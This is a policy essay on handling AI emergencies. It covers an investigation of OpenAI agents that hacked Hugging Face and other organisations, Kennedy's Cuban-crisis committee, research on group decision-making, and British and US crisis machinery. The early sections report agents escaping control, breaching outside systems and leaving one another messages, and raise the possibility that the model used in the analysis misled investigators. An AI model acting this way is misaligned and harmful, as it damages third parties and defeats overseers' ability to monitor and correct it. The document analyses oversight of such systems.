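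OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they still decided for themselves whether to notify, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to develop a standard as it went along. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations, but its head of safeguards, David Orr, said a long investigation had found no breaches of Australian government systems. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. With that many incidents, a company needs a standing rule because executives cannot debate each case from scratch.

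### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI set the dates and could redact any non-public information. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had produced. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

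The investigators had substantial access to information about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI invited them back twice, providing a fuller set of transcripts the second time after they had pointed out gaps. But the agreed terms gave them no mandate to examine the company's behaviour, and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The period in scope began on 26 June, so it included the day when on-call staff advised against stopping the test, but the investigators could not examine that advice.

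They also could not check OpenAI's report, which they did not see before publication. In it, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the only support for it is OpenAI's own statement.

The investigators accepted no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this pressure affected their judgment calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Even careful investigators can be captured this way, because the company that chose them can decide not to choose them again.

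A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the online forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The reader argued that if companies would not grant this voluntarily, lawmakers should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity. METR had already called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigator with legal powers could ask who advised whom on 27 June without being invited to investigate.

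### Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and the courts

In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer with employee-level access. On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

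OpenAI already had a board committee in July, so creating one would add little. A deadline for telling the committee about serious incidents would help more, given how late Altman heard about the Medicare breach.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the arrangement to the accord and offered the evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that this offer falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

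Apollo's published terms are better than those of an earlier trial. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers could not independently disclose what the company had redacted from their public summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

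Evaluators like these could help before an emergency. Someone studying training runs in May might have noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and asked why nobody had stopped them. The evaluators are less suited to reviewing a crisis afterwards, because their assignments cover models, training and monitoring rather than how managers decide. Apollo is also not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives the company a reason to cooperate. But much of what happened on 27 June may survive only in the memories of the people on call, so Apollo might be unable to establish it independently.

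Those people may also have become more reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The company says all three had broken its rules on handling information, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the breach, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The public evidence does not settle who is right. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, which has not happened. They also wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak". If so, the firings have discouraged internal dissent whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for them.

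A court may achieve more than the invited reviewers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging among other things that it had ignored or missed signs of escaping agents before the attack (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes to how the company works (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. Bonta also cites 80 known incidents, but these are cases of lost control during testing that OpenAI reported, not confirmed attacks (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

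Litigation can force a company to hand over internal messages and make its staff testify, which neither METR nor Apollo can do. But it is slow and adversarial, and a settlement could keep the evidence from the public.

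## Membership and organised dissent in Kennedy's Executive Committee

No rule obliged OpenAI's responders to convene anyone when they found agents passing messages in June 2026. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy convened his senior officials within three hours of telling his brother that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. They advised him until the crisis eased twelve days later, while letters between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive. The group became the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. Kennedy secretly taped its White House meetings, so historians can compare what members said with what they later claimed.

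### Who was in the room

Kennedy chose members mostly by office. His *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962) formally created the committee on 22 October, six days after it first met. It listed twelve officials, with the President as chairman, and set a daily meeting for 10 a.m. Most of the twelve ran or helped run the departments responsible for diplomacy, defence, intelligence and finance. Attorney General Robert Kennedy was there largely because he was the President's brother, and Llewellyn Thompson because he had been ambassador to Moscow.

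The membership list was a poor guide to attendance. Eighteen people took part on 19 October, before the committee formally existed, and seven of them never became members, including Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who no longer held office. The Miller Center's *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) lists twelve people at one meeting on 27 October, and a second Miller Center page lists eighteen at another that day. Vice President Lyndon Johnson and Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, attended on and off.

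The President stayed away from some meetings in the first week. Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days* (1969), explains that a break in the President's schedule would have attracted attention, and that even strong men tend to recommend what they think a President wants to hear. But some members still spoke to him outside the meetings. Notes by Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, published by Teaching American History as *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), show that on 19 October both Robert Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, mentioned having spoken to the President that morning. Robert Kennedy did so with a grin and then argued for a blockade, so his colleagues had good reason to suspect that he was expressing the President's view.

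The memoir also claims that the group had no chairman, that everyone spoke as an equal and that Secretary of State Dean Rusk was often absent. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, checked this against the tapes and found that Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings. In Meeker's notes, Rusk acts as chairman, opening the discussion, calling on speakers and dividing up the work.

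### Rival plans on 19 October

By that Friday the group had two main options. A naval blockade would stop further deliveries but leave the missiles where they were. An air strike might destroy them, but would kill Russians and Cubans without warning. One participant thought the advisers had agreed on a blockade the night before, but General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, quickly said that he had not agreed.

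Rusk then pointed out that the decision was the President's and that the group's job was to give him fully worked-out alternatives. He split the group into two teams, one to plan the blockade and the other, under Bundy, to plan the strike. John McCone, the director of the CIA, declined to join the strike team because of his intelligence role. This was sensible, since an official who has helped write a plan may find it harder to report facts that count against it. Nicholas Katzenbach, Robert Kennedy's deputy, joined the blockade team and later visited Bundy's, possibly to act as devil's advocate. As Robert Kennedy left the room, he told Katzenbach, half humorously, to remember whom he was working for.

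The teams worked separately until four o'clock and then criticised each other's plans. In the morning, Taylor had insisted that choosing a blockade meant giving up the air strike. By evening, the exchange had led Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military representatives to accept that a strike could follow if the blockade failed. Robert Kennedy noticed the shift and firmly backed the blockade as a first step. Similarly, an AI body might find that it can restrict a model's network access and still order a full shutdown later.

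The procedure also had faults. The group spent about two hours on the blockade plan and little more than half an hour on the strike. Neither team planned a negotiated exchange, although McNamara said more than once that afternoon that the United States would have to give up at least its missile bases in Italy and Turkey. Stevenson arrived at half past six and said he had "most emphatic views" but, given how the discussion was going, there was no need to express them. Two well-argued plans can make a third option harder to see, and the crisis ended with a settlement close to the exchange that neither team had planned.

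The exercise may also have come too late to affect the main choice. Stern, in another article for History News Network, says Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs that same day to tell them he had decided on a blockade, not to consult them. Robert Kennedy dates the decision to Saturday afternoon and recalls some doubt until Sunday. If Stern is right, the rival plans mainly improved a decision the President had already made. The plans would still have been useful, but the episode would be weaker evidence that organised disagreement led him to the right decision.

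### The smaller meeting about Turkey

On Friday 26 October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally. In *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On*, published by History News Network, Stern uses the tapes to follow the day's argument. Kennedy thought most people would regard the exchange as fair, and he dreaded having to explain a war fought to avoid such a trade. Bundy warned that the allies would feel betrayed. McNamara wanted to reject the demand publicly, and after a Soviet missile shot down an American plane, he urged a dawn attack on the launch site.

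Kennedy let the committee send a letter based on the Friday offer. He then invited eight of its members into the Oval Office. Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy privately tell the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles once the crisis was over, provided that Moscow never called this a bargain. The group quickly agreed, and agreed to tell nobody else. Robert Kennedy delivered the message that evening.

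In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti name nine officials who knew of the deal, including the President. The four committee members missing from their list are Johnson, McCone, Taylor and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon. In participants' accounts collected by the National Security Archive, Bundy counted nine people, but Sorensen, the President's speechwriter, counted six. Either way, the President settled the most important question of the crisis without his full committee. At nine that evening he read the committee a message from NATO's commander about the difficulty of any such trade, according to the State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962). Members outside the smaller group had no way of knowing that he had already offered one.

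Stern concludes that Kennedy stood virtually alone against his advisers. This conclusion fits the Saturday tapes better than the crisis as a whole. Burr and Nuti count McNamara and Stevenson among those who supported removing the Jupiters as part of a settlement, and they note some support from Johnson. But by Saturday McNamara was arguing against the trade, and Stevenson is on neither of the Miller Center's lists for that day.

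A fixed membership list therefore does not determine who advises on the final decision. Kennedy used the smaller meeting to avoid a majority that, in hindsight, favoured the more dangerous course, so a rule against such meetings could have done harm. The same freedom would let a worse leader exclude the one adviser who knows a plan will fail. The smaller meeting also left out the country's chief military and intelligence advisers and the Vice President, who would have had to honour a promise he had never heard of if Kennedy had died that winter.

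In a decision about an AI shutdown, the independent technical expert would probably be the easiest person to leave out of a late meeting between a minister, a security adviser and the developer's chief executive. A reasonable rule would let the decision-maker consult a smaller group as long as it included that expert. Someone would have to record who attended and what they decided, and tell the other members within a day. The Kennedys deliberately left no paper trail, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. A sealed record could have kept the deal secret from NATO for years without relying on the survivors to disclose it, which they did not fully do until 1989.

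### Five members or thirteen

The case for a larger body rests on a result that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose that members vote between two options, that each is right with probability p, and that they judge independently. The chance that a majority of n members is right, where n is odd, is the sum of the chances of every possible correct majority:

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

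C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n. With five members and p = 0.7, the chances that exactly three, four or five are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the chance that a majority is right is about 84%. With thirteen members, the size of Kennedy's committee, it is about 94%.

Eight more members would thus cut the risk of error from 16% to 6%, but this result depends on members making different mistakes. If all thirteen accept one briefing that has a 70% chance of being right, the committee is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member.

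Most cases fall in between. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a briefing is sound four times in five, and that each member is right with probability 0.8 when it is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading. Each member's average is still 0.7. A majority of five is then right about 79% of the time and a majority of thirteen about 81%. The extra eight members add two percentage points instead of ten, because a misleading briefing leads most of them to the same wrong answer. Adding members makes a majority less reliable when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of thirteen 23%.

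Kennedy's advisers depended heavily on shared intelligence. Robert Kennedy admits that the first photographs looked to him like a field cleared for a farm, and that he had to take the experts' word for what they showed. The experts were right, but a month earlier the intelligence agencies had advised that the Soviet Union would not make Cuba a strategic base, and thirteen officials relying on that estimate would all have been wrong.

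A body deciding whether to shut down an AI system would face the same problem if all its information came from the developer. A second team with its own access to the model and its own tests would probably reduce errors more than several extra officials reading the developer's report. The calculation also leaves out disagreements about values, such as how much harm to hospitals or businesses is acceptable in a precautionary shutdown, and extra members may be worth having to address these.

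### Groupthink and the record of real crises

The psychologist Irving Janis began with an earlier failure of Kennedy's, the 1961 attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he asked how able advisers could have approved such a poor plan. His answer was groupthink, which *Beyond Groupthink* summarises as extreme concurrence-seeking in decision-making groups. Members who value the group's unity keep their doubts to themselves, take each other's silence for agreement, and press anyone who objects to stop.

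Janis wanted leaders to hold back their preferences at first and to ask every member to act as a critic. He recommended separate groups working on the same problem, outside experts who would challenge the members, and a devil's advocate at each meeting. Once the group reached provisional agreement, it should hold a second-chance meeting to air remaining doubts. He treated the missile crisis as a success for such methods, achieved by the same President and many of the same advisers as in the Bay of Pigs invasion.

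The tapes, which became available in 1998, only partly fit that picture. On 27 October, the advisers nearly all agreed with one another but openly resisted Kennedy, whereas groupthink usually means going along with the leader. *Beyond Groupthink* adds that many high-level bodies cannot reach a consensus at all. Requiring such a body to raise more objections would mostly slow it down.

Critics also noted that Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, so he could look for groupthink in the failures. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) more systematically examined presidential decisions in 19 international crises since the Second World War for seven symptoms of poor procedure, such as neglecting alternatives or the risks of the preferred choice. Outside experts separately rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict.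 Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

Nineteen crises is a small sample, and a correlation cannot show that better procedure caused the better outcomes, because a desperate situation could produce both hurried meetings and bad results. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) re-examined the Cuban crisis, the best documented of the 19, and argued that Herek and colleagues had relied on accounts that new evidence showed to be incomplete. This objection is serious because errors in the best-documented case make errors in the other 18 more likely. Herek and colleagues replied the same year.

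Later work partly supports the original finding. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow found that group structure and the handling of information were both significantly related to outcomes, while the situation made very little difference. This counts against the idea that the difficulty of a crisis fully explains its outcome, although these studies too depend on the surviving historical accounts. Their earlier paper, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), linked faulty decisions to the lack of an impartial leader, the lack of methodical procedures and pressure towards uniformity, but not to the similarity of the members. For an emergency body, training the chair may therefore matter more than recruiting members with varied backgrounds, at least if they all get the same briefing.

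### Experiments on dissent

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in historical cases. In a hidden-profile experiment, the researcher divides the evidence so that each member's share points to a wrong answer and only the combined evidence points to the right one. Evidence in an AI emergency could easily be divided in the same way. An engineer might know that a model has obtained new passwords, a cloud company might know that someone has rented unusual servers, and an intelligence officer might know that no known group is behind the activity. Each fact alone might have an innocent explanation, but together they might justify a shutdown.

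Groups are bad at pooling information that only some members hold. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Members talked far more about facts they all had than about facts only one of them knew, a difference of two standard deviations. When finding the right answer required combining facts held by different members (a "hidden profile"), groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that discussed more of the unshared facts decided better, so the poor results come partly from what members fail to mention.

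Real disagreement helps groups make better decisions. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 three-person groups chose which of four candidates to hire, and had to pool what each member knew to identify the best one. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with different preferences did better even when every preference was wrong, and better still when one member already favoured the right candidate. Disagreement made discussion more intense and somewhat less biased. A dissenter can therefore help a group even when wrong, which matters in an emergency because nobody knows beforehand which dissenter is right.

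The evidence for assigning someone to disagree is mixed. Schwenk (1990) conducted a meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy, in which someone attacks a plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which one side presents a complete counter-plan. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged advice from a single expert. Schwenk found no clear overall difference between the two methods, so his results do not show that Rusk's two teams were better than one good critic.

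In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a person who really held a minority view with three versions of an assigned advocate. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the advocates. One likely reason is that members can discount an argument they know was assigned. The result is compatible with Schwenk's finding, because Schwenk mainly compared assigned critics with unchallenged advice. An assigned critic seems to be better than none but less useful than a sincere dissenter.

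### Mandated dissent before a shutdown

The evidence favours rules that bring out existing disagreement over rules that create it artificially. Before the chair speaks, each member could privately write down a recommendation, a level of confidence and any relevant fact that others may not have. This takes about ten minutes. If the recommendations differ, the member furthest from the majority would speak first. The notes can reveal only what someone in the room already knows.

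When there is time, the next best choice is to have two teams write rival plans, one for a shutdown and the other for keeping the system running under tight restrictions. The teams would then exchange plans and have equal time to criticise them, with one person responsible for proposing an option that neither team had considered. Whoever is verifying the facts should stay out of both teams, as McCone did. Kennedy's advisers spent about six hours on this, from one o'clock to seven, which is twice as long as the standing body had for its whole decision in the earlier time budget. So a shutdown body would have to draft most of both plans in advance and fill in the details on the day.

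A devil's advocate is best used only when the private notes all agree. The role should go to someone with enough technical knowledge to ask awkward questions, such as what test result would show the alarm is false or how many copies of the model the order would miss. The chair should have to answer in writing before signing the order, so the role does not become a formality.

Most of these experiments used students, who were usually strangers working for about an hour on a problem with a known right answer. Ministers and executives have rank, old quarrels and departments to defend, and they may never learn what the right answer was. The preference for shared information probably carries over to them, since Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing Groups*, found it in medical teams diagnosing patients. The sizes of the effects may not carry over, so the finding that groups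 were eight times worse at hidden profiles may not apply to a cabinet. The studies of real crises involve the right kind of people, but they cannot isolate the effect of a single rule such as private notes.

The experiments also leave out the personal risks of dissent. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes how, after the crisis, two journalists close to Kennedy attacked Stevenson in print for wanting to trade American bases for Cuban ones. Kennedy had secretly taken much the same course. A student who disagrees with two strangers risks very little, but an official who has seen a colleague attacked this way may keep quiet. An assigned role could work better for such officials than the experiments suggest, because it gives them permission to state real doubts.

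## Crisis machinery in Britain and the United States, and its fit for AI

Kennedy put his committee together during the crisis. Britain and the United States now have standing arrangements for managing emergencies. Britain uses COBR (newspapers usually write COBRA), named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where ministers and officials meet. The United States uses the National Security Council and its committees. Neither was designed for an emergency in which a private company, possibly a foreign one, controls the AI system causing the harm.

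### How COBR starts

Local services such as the police and councils handle most British emergencies without involving ministers, according to *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's manual for central government in a crisis. If local services need national help, a lead government department coordinates it, usually the one already responsible for policy in that field. For example, the Treasury would lead if critical financial services failed. COBR is for emergencies that affect the whole country, spread across several sectors or exceed what one department can coordinate. It is also for rare events that differ substantially from existing plans, and an AI emergency would probably be one.

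The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, usually learns of an emergency from another department, from local responders or from its own National Security Watchkeepers, who monitor public information around the clock. Plans for particular risks may also contain triggers. Officials then assess how serious the harm is, how many sectors it affects, whether the lead department can cope and how much public attention there is. They advise the Prime Minister's office, which decides whether COBR should meet. The manual's advice is to activate COBR if in doubt and stand it down later if necessary. This is a good rule for AI, because early evidence will often be ambiguous and an unnecessary meeting is far less disruptive than an unnecessary shutdown.

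Some of these criteria, though, would be met only after an AI emergency was under way. A model that copies itself onto rented servers might disrupt nothing for days and go unnoticed by the press. The British legal definition of an emergency includes events that may cause serious damage, so COBR could meet early, but someone would have to argue for it. A trigger written for AI, such as a developer being unable to account for every running copy of a model, would make that argument unnecessary.

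The Cabinet Office keeps a list of lead departments for known risks. When it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response itself until the Prime Minister's office chooses one. A senior official, the Crisis Senior Responsible Owner, advises the minister in charge and keeps the departments working together. If there is no obvious candidate for this role, the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, fills it until someone else is appointed, so someone holds it from the start even in a crisis nobody planned for.

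### Who attends and how fast they decide

Officials normally meet in COBR first, to identify what ministers need to settle, and ministers meet afterwards. The Prime Minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the head of the lead department chairs the ministers' meeting, and is supposed to set aside their own department's priorities. COBR has no fixed membership. The chair decides who attends according to the agenda, and can invite people from outside central government. Anyone representing a department should have the authority to commit its staff and money on the spot.

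COBR is a Cabinet committee, so its decisions bind every minister, but it does not take over their legal powers. If a shutdown order depended on a power Parliament had given to one secretary of state, that minister would still have to issue the order after COBR agreed to it. Drafters of an AI plan would need to identify that minister beforehand.

The Amber Book suggests a seven-hour timetable from the second day. Departments send their reports within an hour of the start, and the secretariat circulates a shared summary an hour later. Officials meet at hour three. Departments then report again, the secretariat issues a second summary at hour six, and ministers meet at hour seven. This gives ministers fresh information and options that officials have already discussed. But if ministers met once a day and an escaped model doubled its copies every six hours, as in the invented example earlier,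 there would be 16 times as many copies at each meeting as at the last.

The timetable is only indicative, and COBR can run around the clock at first. The Crisis Senior Responsible Owner may also take interim decisions until ministers next meet. This resembles pre-delegation, but the manual does not define the limits of these decisions. An AI plan should define them. For example, it could let the official disconnect government systems from a suspect model immediately, but leave any wider restriction to ministers.

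### Challenge, minutes and the end of the crisis

The Cabinet Office is supposed to provide "robust challenge" while departments develop options, and the Crisis Senior Responsible Owner should consider how to counter groupthink. Neither duty is specific enough to count as mandated dissent. One useful safeguard is that the secretariat's situation cell, which compiles the shared summary, is expected to check what departments report and question anything that does not fit.

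The secretariat also takes minutes, which become part of the government's historical record but are not sent to attendees. The minutes cover the main points of discussion and the chair's summary of the conclusions. A later inquiry could learn from them what COBR decided and the main reasons, but might learn much less about a doubt that an official raised briefly and then dropped.

Under the manual, COBR should typically run for no longer than three to four weeks, because a long activation ties up the people who would have to notice and manage the next crisis. Early on, the Crisis Senior Responsible Owner should define the conditions for standing down. Ministers then normally agree to close COBR at a final meeting, once the situation is stable and someone else is ready to take over. The time limit is guidance, so it is weaker than a sunset clause. It also applies only to the meetings, so any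 restriction that ministers had imposed on an AI model would need its own end date.

Responsibility may pass to a different department for recovery. After a flood, for example, the environment department hands over to the housing and local government department. One condition for the handover is no significant risk of the crisis recurring. This would be hard to establish for AI, as OpenAI's ten-day search for its own running models showed in July. The manual calls an emergency that keeps returning a "rolling crisis" and gives strikes as its example. An AI emergency could easily become one, so whoever took over from COBR would need a condition for reconvening it.

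After a crisis, the Cabinet Office collects lessons about the central response, and each department does the same for its own part. People who took part are well placed to notice practical faults, but they are effectively reviewing themselves. A public inquiry is independent, but its findings usually come years later.

### What Covid-19 showed about the machinery

COBR first met about the new coronavirus in January 2020, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 report of November 2025 called February a lost month and summed up the response as "too little, too late". An early committee meeting therefore doesn't guarantee early government action. For AI, this is a reason to have some measures start automatically when a trigger is met, instead of using the trigger only to call a meeting.

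The pandemic also lasted longer than the kind of crisis officials had designed COBR to handle. In 2020 the government set up two new Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations. The Amber Book, published seven months before the Inquiry's report, makes this pair the usual model for very long emergencies. The Cabinet Office must revise the manual if the government accepts an inquiry recommendation that materially changes the arrangements.

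Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the Deputy Prime Minister, described two further problems at a House of Lords hearing on 9 July (National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). A single department had suddenly felt that it was running the national response to a catastrophe. The welfare department had also wanted to pay vulnerable people, but the health department was not allowed to identify them. Similar limits on sharing information could hamper the response to an AI emergency if one department held a developer's confidential test results and another needed them to decide whether to disconnect a hospital.

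### The American system

Congress created the National Security Council in 1947. The President chairs it, and its members include the Vice President and the heads of the State, Defense, Treasury and Energy departments. Two committees below it do most of the preparation. In the Deputies Committee, the departments' second-ranking officials compare reports, settle what they can and work out options. The Principals Committee, made up of the department heads and usually chaired by the President's national security adviser, resolves remaining disputes or sends the President a recommendation. The department with the relevant legal power then carries out the President's decision. In a fast crisis, several of these stages may happen in one meeting.

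The order resembles the British one, in which officials meet before ministers. But ministers in COBR take a collective decision that binds them all, whereas the principals only advise the President. Presidents can also change the committees by memorandum or work around them, and Kennedy did both in 1962.

Officials apparently issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models without using these committees, although the deputies could have met that Friday morning and questioned the NSA about its findings. A new committee for AI would be just as easy to bypass unless the law or the President's standing instructions required a meeting before an order.

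### Which British department would lead

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the government's AI Security Institute, is the obvious candidate to lead the response, but an AI crisis could also involve other departments' responsibilities. Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company breaks into British hospital systems, and nobody knows whether a foreign government directed it. DSIT understands AI models, the health department is responsible for hospitals and the Foreign Office deals with Washington. The Home Office would normally lead if the break-in looked like a serious national security incident.

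Choosing a lead department would therefore mean guessing the cause, which may not be clear until late in the emergency. Players in the RAND exercises had the same difficulty when they could not tell a Chinese attack from a rogue agent. It would be safer for the Cabinet Office to lead any AI emergency of unknown cause and hand over once the evidence pointed to one department. Its existing rules for unclear cases allow this, but a plan that said so in advance would avoid a first-day argument over who should lead.

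Pauline Neville-Jones, a former security minister, told the National Resilience Committee that she had devised Britain's National Security Council because of the weaknesses of lead departments. Departments would reach an agreement in the Cabinet Office, and then the minister in charge of the lead department would do something quite different. She still had no better alternative to lead departments, partly because each secretary of state controls and answers for a department's money. She proposed involving other departments, and often private companies, before the main decisions.

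Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, defended the model more firmly. He said that departments hold the legal powers, and that a government that concentrated everything in one place might handle only one crisis at a time. De Minckwitz agreed that lead departments could work, but wanted the Cabinet Office to test their assumptions and to take charge of catastrophes. All three witnesses had helped to run or design the present system, and the committee had asked them about national resilience in general. Their evidence supports keeping lead departments for most emergencies, but is less informative about an emergency that starts in DSIT's field and does its damage everywhere else.

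Neville-Jones also found it "slightly odd" that DSIT was at the centre of the government's cybersecurity plans. She thought its main job was to promote science and technology, and that the Cabinet Office would be a more natural place to oversee other departments. Her objection was about cybersecurity, but it probably applies even more strongly to AI emergencies, because a department that has spent years encouraging AI companies to invest in Britain may find it hard to recommend action against one of them.

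### What the AI Security Institute could add

Unlike the European officials in the table-top exercises, a British emergency body would have its own staff who test advanced models. Lord Tarassenko said in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 that the institute was the only non-American government organisation to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Staff who had already tested a model could tell ministers much sooner whether a developer's account of an incident was plausible.

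The institute's access depends largely on companies' willingness to grant it, and its position in government is insecure. Tarassenko pointed out that a future government could close or repurpose it overnight, because it is only a unit within DSIT. He had proposed a bill to make the institute an independent body with a legal duty to test advanced AI and advise the government and Parliament, but the bill was not selected in the ballot for members' own bills.

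Independence would matter inside COBR too. As long as the institute belongs to DSIT, its findings may reach ministers through a department that is also recommending what to do about them. Its staff would do better to report directly to the situation cell. The institute also has no guaranteed seat, because COBR has no fixed members. The government's chief scientific adviser attends when ministers need scientific advice and speaks for SAGE, the emergency scientific advisory group. A simple rule could also require someone who has tested the AI model, or a closely related one, to attend in person whenever COBR discusses restricting it.

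### Bringing in a developer based abroad

The lead department is responsible for contact with private companies, and the Foreign Office for contact with other governments. Companies may share information voluntarily or because a law requires it. The Amber Book says cooperation works best when lines of communication are set up before the crisis. Without them, a warning can go unread, as OpenAI's email to Australia about the Medicare breach did. A direct warning from a foreign company is not one of the usual ways the Cabinet Office learns of an emergency. The Watchkeepers already work day and night, so AI developers could be given their phone number.

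Contacting an AI developer in a crisis is easier than making it follow instructions. McGuinness explained that a bank takes even a polite letter from its regulator seriously because it wants to keep its licence. A developer in California has no comparable British licence to lose. In 2024 the government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Lord Watson complained in the June debate that Parliament was still waiting for them.

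Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if the need is urgent and existing law is not enough. No government has used these powers. Such regulations would be much easier to enforce against a British data centre than against servers in Texas, so a British order could hardly have had the worldwide effect of the American one in June.

COBR's most useful decisions would therefore concern systems in Britain. Ministers could tell hospitals to disconnect an AI service, ask British cloud providers to look for copies of a model, or warn the companies most at risk. For anything beyond that, they would have to persuade the developer or the US government. British planners should know which public services depend on which models, and what those services would do without them for a week. De Minckwitz told the Lords that an exercise called Mighty Oak had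 revealed a lot about where a national power cut would first cause trouble. An exercise on losing a major AI model could show where that loss would first cause trouble.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has the opposite problem. Most of the leading developers are within its reach, but responsibility for them is scattered. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces the announcement. The force has four leaders:

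- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Within 120 days they must deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role government should play. They must also review how developers and others notify the government of hacks, jailbreaks and similar incidents, and recommend ways to improve the government's response. These recommendations concern powers the government already has, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter. The wider membership includes Vice President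 JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, who had defended the June order, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

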